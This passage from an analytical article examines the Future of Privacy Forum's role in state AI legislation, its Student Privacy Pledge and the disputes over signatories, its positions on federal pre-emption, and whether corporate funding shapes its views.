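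Consumer groups opposed the bills too, as did free-market groups. They disliked the exemptions for decisions with human review and the limits on private lawsuits, according to a news report excerpted in *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants for ‘hiding’ work* from the R Street Institute, which was itself a critic of FPF. Workday endorsed the working group's efforts while facing a lawsuit that alleged discrimination by its hiring software.

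On 25 February FPF withdrew from the group. Polonetsky said he did not want misperceptions about the group to damage trust in FPF's non-partisan role. He denied trying to import European-style regulation and said FPF had played no role in the Texas bill and taken no position on it. Capriglione had worked on the bill with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank. The withdrawal may have protected FPF's reputation, but it ended FPF's most direct role in coordinating state AI policy.

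The criticism continued on 7 April, when Senator Cruz, chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Polonetsky about the working group and the two federal grants. He asked FPF to provide, by 21 April, the names of its lobbyists, lists of its AI meetings since January 2024 and every web page it had changed since the 2024 election.

Cruz's best-documented complaint concerned a February 2024 press release. Its title originally said that two federal grants would "Advance White House Executive Order of Artificial Intelligence". After President Trump rescinded that order, FPF changed the title to refer to privacy-enhancing technologies and removed passages about equity. Cruz cited an archived copy of the original. The edit suggests that FPF wanted to distance itself from Biden's policy while the new administration was cancelling equity-related grants, but it does not show that FPF spent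 the money on state bills.

Cruz went further in a Senate Commerce Committee press release, *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, calling FPF a "key player" in creating the Texas bill. He gave no evidence beyond the working group. FPF does not appear to have published a reply to the letter, and Cruz does not appear to have announced any findings.

### Did FPF write or steer the bills?

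No public document shows FPF drafting any of the four bills. But in their open letter, the lawmakers in the working group said they would release drafts of model legislation by early January 2025 and gather feedback in online sessions. The National Law Review article, by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, later described Virginia's HB 2094 as based on the Colorado act and on a model bill the group had developed.

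This supports Ball's claim that the group helped to spread a common framework, at least in Virginia, but it does not explain where the framework came from. Colorado passed its law about eight months before the lawmakers planned to release their drafts, so the model bill was probably not its source. FPF also said that individual lawmakers might write model bills on their own initiative, without endorsement from FPF or the group.

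The term "neutral facilitator" understates FPF's part. Organising meetings and suggesting speakers can influence which ideas legislators hear, even if the legislators make the final choice. FPF also worked on bills outside the meetings. Rice and colleagues wrote that it had "directly engaged with state policymakers on numerous proposals". In February 2024 Rice, who was also FPF's contact for the working group, sent Connecticut's legislature comments on SB 2. The claim that FPF had no role in the Texas bill is credible if it means that FPF did not draft the bill or lobby for it. A broader reading is harder to accept, because Capriglione sat on the committee of a group that FPF had convened to share ideas about AI law.

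The available evidence therefore supports FPF's account of who wrote the legislation, but also its critics' claim that it had influence. How much influence it had is unclear, because the lawmakers had their own political reasons to act and the records of the meetings are private.

### Tracking state AI laws

FPF also influences the debate by deciding which bills to follow and how to describe them. For 2025, Gluck and colleagues tracked 210 bills in 42 states that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted 1,033 AI bills that year. The totals differ mostly because FPF chose to leave out bills that only mentioned AI in passing or changed criminal law, along with those on subjects such as elections and farming. It kept bills on government use of AI if they would affect companies that sell to the state.

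The authors sorted the bills into four main groups:

- particular uses of AI, such as health care or hiring
- particular technologies, such as chatbots
- legal liability and accountability
- government use and strategy

They meant to classify each bill by its main focus, but this can be difficult. For example, their supplement puts Utah's law on mental health chatbots in three groups.

The Future of Privacy Forum counted 20 of the 210 bills as enacted, or about 9%. That percentage is somewhat misleading because the 210 include bills solely about government use, while the 20 exclude such laws. The 20 are 12.5% of the roughly 160 bills that placed obligations on industry. A bill counted as enacted once both chambers had passed it, and nine of the 20 were still waiting for a governor's decision when the report came out in October 2025, so any veto would lower the count.

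The main finding was that states had turned away from broad laws like Colorado's. No state passed a new stand-alone law on high-risk AI in 2025, although Connecticut added rules on automated decisions to its privacy law. Legislatures preferred narrower measures, often requiring companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI. They passed five chatbot bills, after none became law in 2024. Democrats sponsored about 75% of the bills FPF tracked, but Republicans sponsored about 41% of those that passed, including measures on government use of AI.

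Figures for earlier years are hard to compare with FPF's 20, and adding them together would not give a meaningful three-year total. The lawmakers' open letter counted states and territories instead of laws, and it included resolutions, which usually have no legal force. By its count, 18 states and Puerto Rico adopted AI laws or resolutions in 2023, and 31 states and two territories did so in 2024.

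In 2026 Justine Gluck and Rafal Fryc compiled a separate FPF tracker for chatbot legislation. Gluck also signed the letter to Colorado, which compares the exemptions in five states' chatbot laws. The tracking thus gives FPF detailed knowledge it can use when advising regulators.

### A federal standard

FPF has long preferred a national approach. Polonetsky wrote in January 2025 that the US needed federal AI rules with strong protections against the most important risks, and that states would keep legislating until Congress acted. In March the Future of Privacy Forum (2025) gave the White House a more detailed position, supporting "balanced" pre-emption, in which a strong federal framework would replace broad state privacy and AI laws that cover many industries. It argued that companies often can't adapt a national product to each state's rules.

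FPF also wanted limits on pre-emption. Since "artificial intelligence" can describe most modern software, a badly written federal law could free companies from ordinary rules on negligence, defective products or civil rights. FPF said Congress should leave narrower state laws in place, such as those on sexual deepfakes, unless it replaced them with comparable protections. It also said states should keep control over local matters such as facial recognition in shops and the use of AI by police and schools.

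The federal government has since moved towards pre-empting state AI laws, but has not settled how far to go. According to a slide deck from the IAPP and FPF, hosted by the law firm FKKS, a December 2025 executive order aimed to displace state AI laws but could not do so by itself. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes the draft as combining pre-emption with rules on transparency and audits. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares it with state laws on the most powerful models and finds their definitions largely the same. The draft would allow penalties of up to $1 million a day.

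The March 2025 comments remain FPF's clearest statement on which state laws Congress should displace. SB 189 would probably be one of those laws because it covers many industries. Yet in July 2026 FPF told Colorado that the state's rules could influence how other states reconcile their privacy and AI laws.

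## Does corporate funding shape its positions?

A national law that replaced broad state laws would suit many of the companies that fund FPF. This kind of overlap between FPF's positions and its funders' interests has made privacy advocates suspicious since 2008, long before opponents of regulation attacked FPF in 2025. The advocates argue that companies fund a moderate privacy group so that reform, when it comes, will be light.

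### The reception in 2008

Talking Points Memo, a political news site, made this argument within days of FPF's launch. It wrote that companies knew stricter rules were coming and were funding a group that "appears to put them on the right side of the issue" but would almost certainly work to keep reforms from becoming too onerous. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, quoted the passage in a mocking blog post. Neither the ACLU nor the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had heard of FPF before. The ACLU was also angry that the money came from companies that had given customers' phone records to the government without warrants. FPF had no record yet, but an early incident seemed to confirm these suspicions.

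On 29 November 2008 Wolf published an opinion piece in the *Bangkok Post* that criticised Google's data collection and advised the company to follow the example of AT&T, Time Warner Cable and Verizon. *AT&T Launches Google Privacy Attack* (Mark, 2008) pointed out that Wolf's law firm represented all three companies at the time and that AT&T was funding FPF. Wolf disclosed neither connection. Mike Zaneis of the Interactive Advertising Bureau called FPF "a shill for their sole funder, AT&T". Polonetsky replied that Wolf's remarks did not reflect FPF's views.

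Zaneis was not neutral either. He lobbied for the online advertising industry and accused FPF of waging a "covert war" against it. Still, a founder of FPF had praised its funder and attacked that funder's rival without telling readers about the funding. FPF has since gained so many members that favouring one of them would make little financial sense. It is harder to tell whether FPF favours companies in general.

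### The Student Privacy Pledge

The Student Privacy Pledge is the best test of this, because it ran for ten years and outsiders could compare companies' promises with their conduct. FPF launched it in October 2014 with the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade body. Companies that provided online services to schools made a dozen commitments, including not to sell students' personal information or use it to target advertising, and to maintain a comprehensive security programme. The White House endorsed the pledge. Google at first declined to sign but joined in January 2015 (Cavanagh, 2015, *Google Commits to Pledge on Student-Data Privacy*). Nearly 500 companies eventually signed.

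The pledge was voluntary, but US consumer law forbids deceptive business practices, so the Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general could act against a company that made the promises publicly and did not keep them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *How the Student Privacy Pledge Bolsters Legal Requirements and Supports Better Privacy* argued that such cases would be much harder to bring without the pledge.

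FPF checked each applicant's privacy policy and terms of service, and said that nearly every applicant had to change its policies or practices before it could join. Those changes would be a benefit, but FPF checked only what companies said in public, not what their software did. After a complaint about a signatory, FPF usually worked with the company to fix the problem. It was reluctant to remove companies because the pledge would then no longer cover their future conduct.

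#### The complaint about Google

EFF (2015) complained to the FTC that Google was breaking the pledge. It argued that the pledge covered the data Google collected when a pupil signed in to a laptop with a school account and then opened YouTube, because Google could collect that data only through a login created for school. Polonetsky told MediaPost that the pledge applied to educational services, not general ones (*Digital Rights Group Accuses Google*).

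EFF also objected to Chrome Sync, a feature that makes a student's bookmarks and settings available on any device. In a statement from the Future of Privacy Forum, Polonetsky said that schools controlled the feature and that he understood Google did not use the data for behavioural advertising. He concluded that the complaint had no merit. The Next Web (2015) reported that Google then cited FPF's and SIIA's criticism of EFF in its defence.

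Google later acknowledged that it collected and mined the data of students who moved from its school services to its consumer ones, though it said it did not use the data to target ads. Herold (2017) wrote in *Mississippi Attorney General Sues Google Over Student-Data Privacy* that this answer left open other commercial uses. The FTC had taken no public action by January 2017, when Mississippi's attorney general sued Google, partly over the pledge. FPF again said that Google was complying. The lawsuit offered no evidence of the tracking it alleged.

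FPF's reading of the pledge was reasonable, since the text excluded general-audience services. But FPF had written that text with a trade association. The episode is therefore weak evidence that FPF bent its rules for Google. It is better evidence that the rules were narrow from the start, because they did not cover the consumer services where Google had the most to gain from the data.

#### The argument over definitions

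In 2016 EFF praised most of the pledge's commitments but argued that its definitions created loopholes. A student's search history might fall outside the pledge if a company did not link it to a name. The pledge also left out companies that supplied laptops and tablets.

In *Student Privacy Pledge Loopholes*, the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) replied that no reasonable reader would interpret personal information so narrowly, and that the FTC could decide what the words meant. It argued that companies should not have to redesign a general product because a school happens to use it, since they may not know that a school is using it. FPF also said that state laws used similar definitions. This is weaker support than it seems, because FPF said in the same reply that the pledge had been a basis for the wording of later state laws.

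FPF revised the Student Privacy Pledge in 2020 to cover more data and to require companies to consider privacy when designing products. In an EFF article, *FPF's 2020 Student Privacy Pledge*, Ferrari (2021) found that the new version exempted "de-identified" data without defining it. A company might replace students' names with ID numbers and claim the exemption. The gap is surprising because FPF had argued in *Shades of Gray* that such data still needs safeguards. Ferrari also objected that FPF had no system for regularly checking whether signatories complied.

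#### Were signatories ever punished?

FPF rarely sanctioned anyone. In 2018 it placed the College Board, which runs the SAT university admissions exam, "under review" after an investigation found that the College Board was selling student data. FPF restored its status a year later, after the College Board banned colleges and other partners from passing the data on. In 2020 Consumer Reports' *Student Tracking and the College Board* found that the College Board was sending information about students' activity to Facebook, Google and others. The College Board was still in good standing in 2022.

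The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) first removed a company from its Student Privacy Pledge in August 2022, after hackers had stolen data on millions of students from Illuminate Education, a school software company. FPF explained in *FPF Drops Illuminate Education from Student Privacy Pledge* that Illuminate would not say whether it had encrypted all student data. FPF referred the company to the FTC and to the attorneys general of California and New York. Doug Levin, who heads a school cybersecurity organisation, told The 74 in *Illuminate Ed Pulled from 'Student Privacy Pledge' After Massive Data Breach* that FPF considered removing companies only when the national media had criticised them.

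The next known removal fits Levin's description. In early 2025 FPF dropped PowerSchool, another school software company, after a widely reported breach. PowerSchool had apparently not protected the breached account with multi-factor authentication, and it did not give FPF further information within 30 days. The two removed companies make up about 0.4% of signatories. Without regular checks, FPF could not have known whether this low rate meant that most companies kept their promises.

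In November 2025 Illuminate agreed to pay $5.1 million to California, Connecticut and New York. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cited the pledge among the company's public assurances about security. According to Regulatory Oversight's *Key Takeaways From California, Connecticut, and New York's $5.1M Settlement With Education* (2025), the states also accused Illuminate of claiming to comply with the pledge after FPF had dropped it. The case supports FPF's claim that regulators could use the pledge, but they did so only after it had ended, and they also relied on student privacy laws that applied to Illuminate whether or not it had signed.

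#### Why FPF ended it

FPF retired its Student Privacy Pledge on 25 April 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Student Privacy Pledge* (2025) says the pledge had served its purpose because more than 40 states had passed student privacy laws, many of them stricter. In Mollenkamp's *Edtech's 'Privacy Pledge' Is Going Away* (2025), Verdi, FPF's head of policy, said the pledge was not designed for the problems AI raises. Signatories are still bound by the pledge for data they collected while they took part in it.

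Some critics called the pledge an attempt to prevent regulation. If that was the aim, it failed. By FPF's count, states passed 130 new student privacy laws between 2014 and 2020. The pledge may have weakened those laws by supplying some of their definitions, but there is no way to know what legislators would have written without it.

### A federal privacy law

FPF's position on a general federal privacy law can be compared more directly with what its members wanted. Polonetsky's *Testimony and Statement for the Record* (2019) urged the Senate to pass a strong national law. It praised many state laws as serious efforts but warned that inconsistent ones could create "a conflicting patchwork". According to *Senate Commerce Committee Hearing on Data Privacy*, a summary by the financial industry group SIFMA, the ACLU's witness at the same hearing said that a federal law should be a minimum that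 states could exceed, and that consumers should be able to sue.

Technology companies wanted nearly the opposite. The Intercept reported in 2019 that NetChoice, which lobbied for Facebook and Google among others, backed a bill that would override state laws and leave enforcement largely to the FTC. Individuals would have had no right to sue under the bill. EPIC, Public Citizen and two other groups that took no corporate money told Congress that overriding stronger state laws would benefit only technology companies.

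The article mainly criticises three corporate-funded think tanks, all of which favoured pre-emption. It does not mention FPF, so it supports only the general argument about industry money. The think tanks' shared position does not prove that funding changed their views, because companies may fund groups that already agree with them.

FPF departed most clearly from the companies' position in 2022, when Congress was considering the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which combined broad pre-emption of state laws with a limited private right of action. Lee (2022), in *Testimony and Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee on FPF's behalf that the right to sue would give consumers greater protection than state laws did. He added that the history of civil rights enforcement showed the value of such a right, particularly for people from marginalised communities. He also praised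 the bill's ban on targeted advertising to people under 17 and its yearly assessments of large companies' algorithms.

Byte Back reported that the US Chamber of Commerce, by contrast, firmly opposed any "blanket private right of action". A witness from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law thought the bill's private right of action was too restrictive, according to SIFMA's *HEC Hearing on Protecting America's Consumers*.

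FPF therefore stood between the two camps on lawsuits. It was closer to the companies on pre-emption, including in its 2025 comments to the White House, although its proposal there would have kept many narrower state laws. There is a good case for this position that has nothing to do with funding. Only five states had general privacy laws in June 2022, so a national law would have given new rights to people in the other 45, though Californians had more to lose. Lee's support for lawsuits may also not have upset FPF's members much, since some of them might have accepted a limited right to sue in return for a single national standard.

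### FPF's defence

FPF's main defence is that it has many supporters who do not all want the same thing. Lee's and Polonetsky's testimonies both include a note that the views expressed are not necessarily those of FPF's supporters.

FPF's members have conflicting interests on some questions. For example, FPF asked Colorado to make AI developers disclose more to their customers, which would help employers and banks but burden software companies. FPF has members in all of these groups. Most companies, however, would benefit from uniform national rules and fewer lawsuits. A varied membership makes FPF less likely to favour one company over another, but it does much less to prevent a general tilt towards business.

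The academics and advocates on FPF's advisory board could correct such a tilt, but the advisory board has no vote. Some people close to FPF have criticised large technology companies. Danielle Citron, a law professor who later served on its board of directors, told Herold in 2017 that Google had a history of tracking people who did not want to be tracked.

FPF also publishes much of its work, so outsiders can test its reasoning. Ferrari, for example, pointed out that the 2020 pledge borrowed a definition from a California law that FPF had itself criticised as hard to apply. But readers can't see the advice companies gave in private or the subjects FPF decided not to pursue.

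Another argument is that good privacy policy requires knowledge that only practitioners have. Research on other advocacy groups gives this some support. For *The Labor of Digital Privacy Advocacy in an Era of Big Tech*, Holt and Parks (2021) interviewed ten staff members at six advocacy organisations in Washington and five other experts. They found that staff often relied on companies for information when assessing technology and setting their agendas. With Congress deadlocked, some also tried to get companies to voluntarily adopt measures they could not get into law.

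These interviews were few and mostly from December 2018, but they suggest that refusing corporate money does not make a group independent of companies. FPF's contact with corporate privacy officers is therefore less unusual than its critics imply. Unlike groups that refuse corporate money, however, FPF depends on those companies for most of its income, so it has more to lose by offending them.

### Control, emphasis and access

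Critics often treat three different claims as one: that funders dictate FPF's conclusions, that their money influences its topics and tone, and that members gain access to policymakers.

There is little evidence that funders dictate conclusions. No published document or account from a former employee shows a company ordering FPF to change a position. Wolf's 2008 article and FPF's defence of Google both helped large companies, but neither shows that anyone gave instructions. Lee's testimony on lawsuits is hard to reconcile with direct corporate control.

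There is a stronger case that funding influences FPF's topics and tone. FPF has put much of its effort into voluntary commitments, and it wrote the pledge with a trade association and its recommended employment practices with companies that sell the software. Both documents left out independent audits and favored cooperation over penalties. Money may not be the only cause, since Polonetsky and several directors came from corporate privacy offices and may have held these views anyway. But a group that regularly called for bans and large fines would probably find it harder to sell memberships to the companies affected.

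The claim that FPF gives companies access to legislators is the easiest to document. FPF advertises this access and gave companies seats alongside Maroney on its AI Leadership Council, although the multistate working group kept companies more distant. Large companies can also reach legislators through their own lobbyists, so the added benefit of FPF may be a setting where their arguments look less like lobbying.
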